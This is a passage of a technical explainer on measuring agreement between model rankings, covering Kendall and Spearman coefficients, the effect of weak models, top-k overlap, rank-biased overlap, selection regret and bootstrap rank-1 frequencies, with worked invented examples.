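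The median absolute rank shift is less affected by a few configurations that move a long way. It is 1 in the invented example. For 96 configurations in unrelated orders it would be about 28, and a reported shift of 15, for example, is hard to judge without that figure. Shifts also depend on how close the scores are. If twenty configurations are within one point of each other, a one-point change can move a configuration twenty places.

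### The effect of weak models

We can add a seventh configuration, G, that barely works and scores 0.50 both in cross-validation and on the test. The order of the other six stays the same.

| Measure | A to F | A to G | A, B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.98 | −0.65 |
| Spearman | 0.77 | 0.86 | −0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| Discordance rate | 20% | 14% | 67% |

Every coefficient rises, Pearson's almost to 1, because G scores clearly worse than the other configurations in both evaluations. The two rankings mostly disagree on the order of the three best configurations.

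With enough weak models, a coefficient can look respectable even if the order of the good ones is random. Take ten good models whose two orders are unrelated, and add weak models that both rankings always place below them. The expected coefficients depend on whether the weak models are also in random order:

| Weak models added | Kendall, weak models in random order | Spearman, same case | Kendall, weak models in the same order twice |
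|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Yilmaz and colleagues found this pattern in TREC, a yearly evaluation of search engines that uses shared test collections. They compared the official ranking of systems in the eighth TREC with a ranking based on fewer judgments, for which assessors had judged only the documents that at least one system placed first. Kendall's coefficient was 0.733 over all systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. Among the ten best it was −0.378, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of more pairs than they agreed on. When assessors judged each system's first six documents, the overall coefficient rose to 0.898, just below the conventional threshold for treating rankings as equivalent, but the coefficient among the ten best was still only 0.156.

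Pearson's coefficient can be even more misleading when the list includes a few outliers. Mathur and colleagues found that YiSi-2, an automatic metric of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English-to-German systems. When they removed two very poor systems, the correlation fell to −0.01.

The choice of models can even reverse the sign of the coefficient. In *BenchScope* (2026), the Spearman coefficient between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark is about −0.68 for language models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Across a wide range of sizes it is about +0.5, because larger models generally do better on both. Comparing only a few strong models can also inflate the coefficient. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that nearly any two benchmarks correlate when only a handful of leading models have scores on both, since the strongest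 model overall tends to win on each.

Having many weak models that are hard to tell apart can also lower a coefficient. Ten good models in the same order in both rankings, followed by thirty weak ones in random order, have an expected Kendall coefficient of only 0.44. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, found this effect when he ranked the pages of the English Wikipedia by number of incoming links and by Google's PageRank, two measures of importance. The top twenty pages were nearly the same, yet Kendall's coefficient was 0.75. It was 0.31 among the very large number of pages with only one or two incoming links.

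The remedy is to recompute the coefficient among only the leading models. If the development ranking will be used to choose a model, the leaders should come from that ranking, for example its top ten or twenty configurations. To remove only outliers, Mathur and colleagues suggest dividing each score's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and leaving out any model for which the result exceeds 2.5. Outliers hardly affect this rule. G's test score is 5.2 of these units below the median, so the rule excludes G. The coefficient with all models is still worth reporting, because an outlier can also reveal a serious error. For example, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and removing that system raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

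The coefficient can be lower among the leaders even if cross-validation judges good models as well as it judges the rest, because the leaders' scores are closer together and the same amount of noise reverses a larger share of pairs. Coefficients for small groups also vary widely. Mathur and colleagues computed Pearson's coefficient for successive groups of four German–English translation systems, sorted by human rating. The correlation between human ratings and BLEU, a metric based on word overlap, was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth. They found no consistent relation between the quality of the systems and the reliability of the metrics, and concluded that ten to fifteen systems per language pair were too few to test for one.

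Ferro found a case where removing weak systems matters little. He built a large set of search engines by combining standard components, then correlated the rankings that eight evaluation measures produced. Removing the weak systems changed the coefficients, but they still showed much the same similarities between measures. This result only covers comparisons between coefficients computed on the same systems. Comparing one development ranking with one official-test ranking usually gives a single coefficient, and people interpret its value directly.

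### Giving the top more weight

A different approach keeps all the models but gives more weight to errors near the top. Yilmaz and colleagues do this with average-precision correlation. It goes down the ranking under examination and computes, for each position from the second onwards, the share of the models above it that the reference ranking also places above it. If $C(i)$ is the number of such models for position $i$,

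$$\tau_{ap} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1.$$

For the development ranking A to F, with the official-test ranking as the reference, the five shares are 0, 1/2, 1, 1 and 4/5, which give a coefficient of 0.32. Kendall's coefficient for the same lists is 0.60. The two coefficients have the same expected value when errors are spread evenly over the list, so the lower value here indicates that the errors are concentrated at the top.

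The same paper gives an example with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. The orders 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 both have a Kendall coefficient of 0.64, but the average-precision correlation is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

The coefficient depends on which ranking is the reference. With the development ranking as reference, it is 0.52 for the six configurations. When neither ranking is the true one, Yilmaz and colleagues recommend averaging the coefficients from both directions, which gives 0.42 here. Urbano and Marrero extend the coefficient to rankings with ties.

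Vigna's weighted tau instead weights each pair when computing Kendall's coefficient, even with ties. If the weight is the sum of the reciprocals of the two development ranks, the reversal of A and B counts $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$, and that of E and F counts $1/5 + 1/6 = 0.37$. The coefficient is then 0.48, or 0.59 if the weights use official-test ranks. The weights are a matter of judgement, so weighted coefficients are comparable only if they use the same weighting scheme.

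Top-weighting reduces the effect of weak models but doesn't remove it. For the cheap TREC ranking, average-precision correlation was 0.609, while Kendall's coefficient among the ten best systems was −0.378. In the invented case with ten good and ten weak models, each group in random order, average-precision correlation would still be about 0.38. It is useful alongside a coefficient for the leading models or a count of the top-k overlap, but it is a poor replacement for either.

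### Intervals for a coefficient

With six models, two completely unrelated rankings would have a Kendall coefficient of 0.6 or more in 49 of the 720 possible orders, or 7% of the time. A coefficient from so few models therefore needs an interval. The standard method transforms the coefficient so that its distribution is closer to normal. For Kendall's coefficient the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}\tau \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{n-4}}\right).$$

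For $\tau = 0.6$, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.92 with six models, and from 0.51 to 0.68 with 96. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and independently chosen models. The 96 models are variations on a few recipes, so they are not independent, and their interval should be wider than the formula gives.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and colleagues' advice to use at least ten models when estimating the agreement between benchmarks. The paper uses fifteen. With that many models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so fifteen models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

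Resampling avoids the assumption of normality, but researchers then have to decide what to resample. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, distinguish three procedures. Applied to a development and an official-test ranking, they answer different questions:

- Resampling test cases keeps the configurations fixed and draws new test sets. The interval shows how much the agreement between the rankings of these particular configurations would vary on other tests of the same kind.
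- Resampling models keeps the test set fixed and draws new lists of configurations. The interval shows how much the coefficient depends on which configurations the study happened to include.
- Resampling both is appropriate for a general claim that cross-validation predicts the results of such tests, for configurations and test cases like those in the study.

A confidence interval based on test cases alone is often too narrow for the general claim. Deutsch and colleagues showed this for correlations between automatic summarization metrics and human ratings. They randomly split the summarization systems and the documents into halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the other half's correlation. They did this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

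| What they resampled | Share of held-out correlations inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Documents | 58%, 70%, 68% |
| Systems | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| Both | 82%, 98%, 94% |

The 95% target is a little strict because the held-out correlation is also noisy. If both halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation contains the other half's estimate about 83% of the time. Intervals from resampling only documents contain it less often than that. The systems were the larger source of variation, and adding documents doesn't help with it. In the later *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), scoring many more documents narrowed the intervals that account for both sources by 14% and 12% on two datasets, but narrowed those that account for systems alone by only 1% and 6%.

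Confidence intervals for rank correlations can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, a widely used metric for evaluating summaries, Deutsch and colleagues obtained an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the Kendall correlation with human judgments, using a dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents. This means ROUGE-2 might order anywhere from about one in twelve to more than half of the system pairs differently from human judges.

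Resampling only the official test cases leaves out the noise in the development ranking. Including that noise requires drawing a new sample of development participants and repeating the cross-validation for every configuration. Resampling the test cases also tends to place the interval for the rank correlation too low. A resampled test set has the chance errors of the original plus new ones from the resampling, so its ranking usually agrees less with the development ranking than the original did.

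### The stability score of Benchmark²

Resampling test cases can also measure how stable a single test's ranking is. In *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) draw 1,000 bootstrap samples and compute Kendall's coefficient between each resampled ranking and the original. The coefficient was 1 for every sample in a simulated contest where the five algorithms had clearly separate scores, but it varied widely in a contest with no real differences between algorithms.

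Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, compare the resampled rankings with each other. Their stability score is the average over all pairs of $K = 100$ samples,

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tau(r_i, r_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the ranking from sample $i$. They call a score above 0.7 high, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything lower low. Across 15 benchmarks for language models, the full benchmarks averaged 0.59. A selection of about 35% of the questions, chosen for separating strong models from weak ones, reached 0.69.

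The cut-offs correspond to discordance rates of 25% and 15%. At the lower limit of "high" stability, two samples of a benchmark's own questions rank about one pair in seven in opposite orders. The labels differ from those for other uses of the same coefficient. Qian and colleagues place the lower cut-off at 0.4 instead of 0.5 for agreement between two benchmarks, and a value of 0.75 would indicate noticeable changes by the convention in search research. The cut-offs do not apply to Spearman's coefficient, where 0.7 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.51.

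The mix of models matters more for interpreting the stability score than labels such as "high". The 11 models in the study have from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and their average scores on the full benchmarks range from 28.5% to 69.1%, so many of the 55 pairs are easy to order. If the order of the best five models were completely random from sample to sample and everything below them were fixed, ten pairs would be random. On average, half of those would be discordant between any two samples, and the stability score would be $1 - 2 \times 5/55 = 0.82$. With a random top six it would be 0.73, still "high". A benchmark can thus score above 0.7 even if it can't order the better half of the models at all. As with any other coefficient, the stability score should therefore be calculated a second time among the leaders.

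Wiesenfarth's group compares each resampled ranking with the original. Comparing resampled rankings with each other usually gives a lower correlation, because both rankings then contain resampling noise. The correlation between a development ranking and an official-test ranking also depends on noise in cross-validation and on any real difference between the two datasets. Judging whether that correlation is low for its circumstances requires a noise ceiling computed for the same models and sample sizes, rather than a fixed cut-off.

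A ranking can also be highly stable yet differ from the one it was meant to preserve. Qian and colleagues filtered out questions that smaller models answered correctly and larger models of the same family got wrong. Their strictest filter kept 58% of the questions and raised stability to a perfect 1.00, but the Kendall coefficient with the full benchmark's ranking fell to 0.87. Removing these questions makes the expected order, with larger models above smaller ones, more stable whether or not it is correct.

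## Overlap among the top models and the cost of a wrong choice

Someone who needs one good model, or a shortlist for further testing, can compare the top models in the two rankings instead of relying on a correlation over the whole list. They can also calculate how much test score they lose by using cross-validation to choose a model.

### Counting shared leaders

Top-k overlap, $O_k$, is the number of configurations that are among the first $k$ in both rankings. Dividing it by $k$ gives the normalised overlap $A_k = O_k/k$, which runs from 0 to 1. Top-k churn is $1 - A_k$, the share of one ranking's top $k$ that is missing from the other's. Some papers, such as *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which is about visibility in AI search, use the Jaccard index instead. It divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists:

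$$J_k = \frac{O_k}{2k - O_k}.$$

For a given $k$, each of these numbers determines the others, but their values differ. Two lists that share half their members have a normalised overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33. For the six invented configurations, the results are:

| k | Development top k | Official-test top k | Shared | Normalised overlap | Jaccard | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
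| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B, C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, A, D, F | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The overlap rises from none at $k = 1$ to complete at $k = 3$, so an author could truthfully report either total disagreement or perfect agreement, depending on the choice of $k$. The count also ignores the order within the top $k$, and a configuration that just misses the cut-off counts the same as one that comes last. It is best to choose $k$ before seeing the results, based on how many models one could keep.

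On a small test, several configurations may tie at the cut-off. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes how to average over all possible ways of breaking the tie. If three configurations tie for third to fifth place, each is in the top three in a third of the cases, so it counts as a third of a member. Breaking ties by name inflates the agreement, because configurations that tie in both rankings then appear in the same order.

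### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose the two rankings of $m$ models are unrelated. Each of the $k$ development leaders then has a chance of $k/m$ of being in the official test's top $k$, so the expected overlap is $k^2/m$. The exact probabilities follow the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing $k$ balls from an urn of $m$ balls, $k$ of them marked:

$$P(O_k = o) = \frac{\binom{k}{o}\binom{m-k}{k-o}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad P(O_k = 0) = \frac{\binom{m-k}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

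With six models, two unrelated rankings have the same top three once in twenty times, so the perfect overlap in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. In a long list, a low overlap is also weak evidence. With 96 models, unrelated rankings share an average of 0.26 of their top five models, and 76% of the time they share none. Ishikawa and Duke found one shared configuration in the top fives of their depression audit, which is above the chance average even though the other four differ.

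The p-value of an overlap also depends on the length of the lists. In *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, Fury, Batliwalla and colleagues ranked 22,283 gene measurements for each of three autoimmune diseases by how much each measurement differed between patients and healthy people. For any two of the diseases, the p-value of the overlap changed greatly as the lists grew from 10 to 500 genes. They conclude that such a p-value means little without an explanation of how the list length was chosen.

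### The overlap a correlation predicts

A correlation between the two sets of scores also implies a certain overlap among the top models. We rescale both scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. A model is then in the top $k$ of $m$ models when its score exceeds the cut-off $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha = k/m$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

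Models with a development score of $x$ have test scores with mean $rx$ and variance $1 - r^2$. The share of them above the test cut-off is therefore $\Phi\big((rx - z)/\sqrt{1-r^2}\big)$. Averaging this over all models above the development cut-off gives the chance that a development leader is also a test leader,

$$q = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_z^\infty \varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{rx - z}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)dx,$$

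where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The expected overlap is about $kq$. If $r = 0$, then $q = \alpha$ and the formula reduces to $k^2/m$.

For the top five of twenty models, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $z$ is 0.67. With a correlation of 0.7, the integral is 0.150, so $q = 0.60$ and the expected overlap is about 3 models. The expected overlap is about 2.4 for a correlation of 0.5 and a little under 4 for 0.9. The formula is exact only for very long lists and slightly overestimates the overlap for twenty models. Unrelated rankings would share 1.25 models on average, but would share at least three in 7% of cases. A single top-five overlap from twenty models therefore barely distinguishes a correlation of 0.7 from none.

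The next table gives $q$ for smaller and larger groups of leaders, along with the discordance rate that the same correlation implies.

| Correlation | Discordance rate | Shared in top half | Top quarter | Top tenth | Top twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 38% | 22% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 75% | 60% | 47% | 39% |
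| 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 77% | 69% | 64% |

With 100 models and a correlation of 0.7, the top five in development and the top five on the test should have only about two models in common. The development leaders' test scores fall back towards the average, while the cut-off for a small top group is high. The top 5% in development average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so they average $0.7 \times 2.06 = 1.44$ on the test, and most fall short of the 1.64 needed to be in the top 5% there. The top half average 0.80 in development and 0.56 on the test, well above their cut-off of 0.

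Real scores can depart from this model. The overlap at the top will be smaller than the table shows if a group of weak models produces most of the correlation, and larger if a few models are far ahead of the rest.

*Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) used a similar model to compare a noisy ranking with the true one, and found that top-k overlap is much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's coefficient. Part of this difference comes from the scales. The paper expresses Kendall's coefficient as the share of pairs in the same order, which is 50% for unrelated rankings, while the overlap can fall to $\alpha$.

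They applied the model to six cancer datasets in which researchers had ranked genes by how well they predicted patients' outcomes. A study would need around 1,000 patients for its observed top 1% of genes to share about half its members with the true top 1%. The published lists came from a few hundred patients at most.

### Measures without a sharp cut-off

Plain overlap treats two top-ten lists in exactly opposite orders as a perfect match. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, wanted such lists to be about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common. Their version of Kendall's distance looks at every pair of items that appear in at least one of the lists, and adds up penalties:

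- If both items are in both lists, the penalty is 1 for opposite orders and 0 for the same order.
- If one list contains both items and the other only one of them, that one must be ahead in the second list. The penalty is 1 if the first list puts it behind.
- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the lists must disagree, and the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both items and the other neither, their order in the other list is unknown. The penalty is a constant $c$, for which 0 is the optimistic choice and 1/2 the neutral one.

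The distance is largest, at $k^2 + c\,k(k-1)$, when the lists have nothing in common. With $c = 0$, two top-ten lists with the same entries in reverse order are 45 apart out of a possible 100. For the invented configurations, the distance is 1 out of a possible 1 for $k = 1$, 2 out of 4 for $k = 2$, and 2 out of 9 for $k = 3$. The top three no longer look identical, because A is first in one list and third in the other.

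Fagin and colleagues adapt Spearman's footrule similarly, placing every missing item at position $k + 1$ and adding up the differences in position. This gives distances of 2, 4 and 4, out of maximums of 2, 6 and 12. Both distances suit search engines, which return only the start of a ranking, and they would also suit two published top-ten tables. Researchers who have both complete rankings can use the actual positions instead.

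We still have to choose $k$ for these distances. Fagin and colleagues also define an intersection metric, which averages $1 - A_d$ over every depth $d$ from 1 to $k$. For the six configurations, the normalised overlap $A_d$ is 0, 0.5 and 1 at the first three depths, so the distance at $k = 3$ is 0.5.

Rank-biased overlap, introduced by Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, extends the average to all depths but gives the deeper ones less weight:

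$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The persistence parameter $p$ is between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains it with an imaginary reader who goes down both lists together, continuing from each depth to the next with probability $p$. Rank-biased overlap is the average normalised overlap at the depth where this reader stops. The average stopping depth is $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 for $p = 0.5$ and 10 for $p = 0.9$.

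Two complete rankings of the same models agree fully at the last depth, and it is natural to keep $A_d$ at 1 from there on. For the six configurations this gives 0.37 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.84 with $p = 0.9$. The second value looks impressive, but unrelated rankings of $m$ models score on average

$$\frac{1 - p^m}{m(1-p)},$$

which is 0.33 and 0.78 for six models. Both results are therefore barely better than chance. With 96 models and $p = 0.9$, the chance value is only 0.10.

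Software may also stop the sum early. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) recommends continuing until the weights are close to zero, and *Don't Measure Once* notes that a shortened sum is only a lower bound. With $p = 0.9$, stopping after six models lowers the result from 0.84 to 0.31, and even two identical rankings would score only 0.47. Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut-off, but authors have to choose and justify $p$ instead of $k$.

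### The two winners and selection regret

For someone who will use only one model, the most direct measure is the official-test rank of the cross-validation winner. In the invented example, A falls to third. The cross-validation rank of the test winner is also useful because it shows how long a cross-validation shortlist must be to include that model. B ranked second in cross-validation, so a shortlist of two would have been enough.

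Neither rank shows how much the choice costs. Selection regret is the test score lost by taking the cross-validation winner instead of the test winner. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the cross-validation and test scores of configuration $i$,

$$R = \max_i y_i - y_{w}, \qquad w = \arg\max_i x_i.$$

For A it is $0.77 - 0.74 = 0.03$.

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, argue for using regret to judge model selection in a related problem: choosing among 43 models that connect images with text, without any images from the target task. Earlier work had judged selection methods by how many of the true top five models they found and how well they ordered those models. Of two methods compared on a traffic-sign benchmark, only the one that did worse on both measures ranked the best model first.

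Whether 0.03 is a large loss depends on how much the models' scores differ. Kwon and colleagues divide the regret by the distance between the best score and the lowest score that is not an outlier, where an outlier is a score more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile. For the six configurations this gives $0.03/0.08 = 0.38$, so choosing A loses more than a third of that distance. Adding configuration G, which scores 0.50, doesn't change the result because G is excluded as an outlier. Dividing by the full range, including G, would have cut the result to 0.11.

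### Large falls that cost little

If twenty models score within one point of each other on the test, the cross-validation winner can come last and still be at most one point below the best model.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) shows that selection methods can differ widely in agreement but little in regret. The study tested methods that choose, for each case, which of several models should predict whether a student will drop out of an online course. Three of the methods made the designated best choice in 36%, 51% and 51% of cases, but regret ranged only from 8.9% to 10.1%. Regret here is the share of cases where a method picked a model that was wrong when another was right. At least two models were right in 78% of the cases the methods learned from, so the choice of model often made no difference.

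The same logic limits the expected loss when choosing between two models. If their true scores differ by $\Delta$ and the selection data measure that difference with standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, a formula in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\right).$$

The second factor is the chance of picking the worse model. Suppose cross-validation estimates the gap between two models with a standard error of 3 points. If the true gap is 1 point, it picks the worse model 37% of the time, for an average loss of 0.37 points. If the true gap is 6 points, it picks the worse model only 2% of the time, and the average loss is 0.14 points. The average loss peaks at about 0.5 points, when the gap is about 2.3 points. With many models the loss can be larger, because there are more chances for a mediocre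 one to score highest by chance.

### Regret on a noisy test

These are losses in true performance. Regret measured on a small test is usually larger. It is the test winner's score minus the test score of the cross-validation winner, and the test winner's score is too high on average because luck helps a model come first (the winner's curse). The cross-validation winner's test score is unbiased, because the test played no part in choosing it.

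If twenty models are equally good, the true regret is zero whichever one is chosen. But if their test scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, the measured regret averages 7.5 points, because the highest of twenty normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Testing the models on the same people reduces this inflation, because some of the noise is common to all the models and cancels.

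More generally, under the normal model the expected measured regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = s_y\, e_m (1 - r),$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the test scores and $e_m$ the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal values. Suppose the twenty models truly differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that independent noise adds 2 points in cross-validation and 4 on the test. Then $s_y$ is 4.5, $r$ is 0.32 and the measured regret averages 5.7 points. The true regret averages 1.1 points, so most of the apparent cost comes from the test's own noise.

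Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this kind of inflation for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. They compared a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments with 36 alternatives on 3,584 test comments. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) for the identity group where it did worst. The best alternative scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average.

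Using the worst group made the gain from chance about three times as large as it would have been for balanced accuracy on the whole test. On another benchmark, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained more than chance could explain.

Their calculation can be adapted to selection regret by putting the cross-validation winner in the place of the starting prompt:

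1. Calculate how far each other configuration leads the cross-validation winner on the official test. The lead can be negative.
2. Draw a bootstrap test set and calculate the same leads on it.
3. Subtract the original leads from the new ones, which leaves only the resampling noise, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The average is roughly the regret to expect if all the configurations were equally good.

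A measured regret near that average is not evidence that cross-validation chose badly. Another option is to pick the test winner on one half of the test cases and measure its lead on the other half, which removes the winner's curse. But the best model is harder to identify reliably from half the cases, as *Valuing Winners* notes for experiments, and half of a 56-person test is only 28 people.

### RankShift: new scoring rules, different leaders

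Rankings can also change when the models' outputs stay the same. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) compared 16 models that convert document images into structured text, using the 1,355 pages of the OmniDocBench benchmark. Before scoring an output, the software has to match it to the reference text. *RankShift* tried three matching methods, each with two formats of the same reference, and compared the six resulting rankings.

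Switching both the matching method and the format changed the ranking most. It reversed the order of 35.8% of the 120 pairs of models (95% interval 30.0% to 39.2%) and replaced three of the top five. GLMOCR fell from second place to thirteenth, while RolmOCR rose from fourteenth to fifth. Switching the format reversed only 10% of pairs when the software compared each page as a single string of text.

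The churn of 0.60 is close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated rankings of 16 models have an average top-five churn of 0.69, and they share at least two of their top five models 52% of the time. The top-five overlap is therefore no evidence that the rankings agree. The evidence for agreement is the reversal rate, which is below the roughly one-half expected from unrelated rankings.

Smaller changes could also affect which model ranked first. When the models read scanned copies of the same pages, Kendall's coefficient with the original ranking was 0.80 and four of the top five remained, but the leader, dots.ocr, dropped to sixth. Switching between three measures of text similarity gave coefficients of 0.70 to 0.87, yet dots.ocr led on only one of them. Rankings varied more across the nine page types. The top five differed by at least one model between any two types, and by four between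 some.

RankShift doesn't involve cross-validation, but the same problem can affect a comparison between development and official-test rankings. If a benchmark's official scoring software handles answers differently from the code used in cross-validation, the leaders can change even if cross-validation works perfectly. Researchers can rule this out by scoring both sets of predictions with the same software and reference format.

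## How often each model comes first when the test set is resampled

Measured regret depends on which model happens to win the official test. Researchers rarely have another test set to check whether the same model would win again, so they use the bootstrap to simulate new test sets by resampling the one they have. A model's rank-1 frequency is the share of these bootstrap test sets on which it comes first.

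### The procedure

Resampling starts from a table with a row for each of the $n$ test cases and a column for each model. Each cell shows how that model did on that case.

1. Draw $n$ cases at random with replacement, so that a case can appear several times or not at all.
2. Score every model on these cases, counting each case as often as it appears.
3. Rank the models by these scores and record every model's position.
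4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.

If $r_m^{(t)}$ is the position of model $m$ in draw $t$, its rank-1 frequency over $T$ draws is

$$f_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[r_m^{(t)} = 1\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the model came first and 0 otherwise. Counting the other positions in the same way gives a table of rank frequencies, with a row for each model and a column for each position. The 95% rank range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a model's positions. With 1,000 draws, this means sorting the 1,000 positions and discarding the 25 best and the 25 worst.

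Resampling the test set requires no retraining, because the models' predictions stay the same and only the weight of each case changes. On a 56-person test, an average draw leaves out about 20 people and counts some of the others more than once.

Using more draws makes the simulation more precise but can't make up for a small test set. With $T$ draws, a frequency $f$ has a simulation error of $\sqrt{f(1-f)/T}$, so a frequency of 60% is accurate to about 1.5 points with 1,000 draws and 0.3 points with 25,000.

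Wiesenfarth and colleagues built the procedure into challengeR, a free package for the statistics language R. Its "blob plot" has a column for each model and a circle at each position the model reached, with larger circles for more frequent positions. They say the bootstrap frequencies approach the right values when the test is large, but this is true only if no models are nearly tied. The idea is older, and was probably already in use for the 2004 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest whose results Caruana, Joachims and Backstrom (2004) analysed in *KDD-Cup 2004*.

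### Two models on 56 people

Suppose two models, A and B, are tested on the same 56 people. On 42 of them, both models are right or both are wrong. Only A is right on 8 people and only B is right on 6, so A wins by two.

Each person in a bootstrap draw adds 1 to A's lead with probability 8/56, subtracts 1 with probability 6/56 and otherwise changes nothing. A's lead over 56 draws therefore has a mean of 2 and a variance of

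$$56\left[\frac{14}{56} - \left(\frac{2}{56}\right)^2\right] \approx 13.9,$$

which is a standard deviation of 3.73. The lead is a whole number, so in the normal approximation A wins when it exceeds 0.5 and B wins when it is below −0.5:

$$P(\text{A leads}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0.5}{3.73}\right) \approx 0.66, \qquad P(\text{B leads}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5-2}{3.73}\right) \approx 0.25.$$

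The remaining 9% of draws are ties.

A rank-1 frequency of 66% is weak evidence that A is better. Two equally accurate models would split the 14 people evenly only 21% of the time, so one would usually lead by at least this much. If we count each tie as half a win for each model, A comes first in 70% of draws and B in 30%. On larger tests, B's share computed this way is roughly the one-sided p-value of the paired comparison. A would therefore need to come first in about 97.5% of draws to pass the usual two-sided 5% threshold for two models picked in advance.

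If the test set had ten times as many people in the same proportions, only A would be right on 80 of them and only B on 60. A would then lead in 95% of draws and B in 4%.

### Why every model needs the same draw

The procedure scores all the models on the same draw. Drawing separate cases for each model would lose the benefit of pairing, which is greatest for similar models. Suppose A is right on 42 of the 56 people and B on 40, and they disagree on only four, of whom A gets three right. With shared draws, A leads about 78% of the time and B about 10%. With separate draws, A leads 63% of the time and B 30%, even though the models' predictions are the same.

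### Drawing people instead of recordings

The bootstrap treats the units it draws as independent. If a person contributes several recordings, or a document several questions, researchers have to draw people or documents and include all the recordings or questions from each one drawn.

To see why, suppose that each of the 56 people contributed ten recordings and that each model gives the same answer for all ten of a person's recordings. A alone is now right on 80 recordings and B alone on 60. Drawing 560 recordings individually puts A ahead in 95% of draws, because it treats them as if they came from 560 different people. Drawing 56 people, each with all ten recordings, puts A ahead in 66%, as before. A real person's recordings differ, so the error is usually smaller, but drawing recordings individually still makes the ranking look more secure than it is whenever a person's recordings tend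 to favour the same model.

A draw can also contain too few cases of a rare class. If only three people in a test set have the disease, about 5% of draws include none of them, and sensitivity is then undefined. Drawing the sick and the healthy separately avoids this. This method suits test sets whose makers fixed the size of each group in advance, since a new test set of the same kind would have the same group sizes.

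### Ties and near-copies

On small tests, ties for first place are common, and the rank-1 frequencies depend on how the software handles them.

| Rule for ties | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 66% | 25% |
| Give all tied models the best position | 75% | 34% |
| Share first place equally | 70% | 30% |
| Break ties alphabetically | 75% | 25% |

Only the alphabetical rule favours a model arbitrarily. challengeR gives all tied models the best position, so its first-place frequencies can add up to more than 100%.

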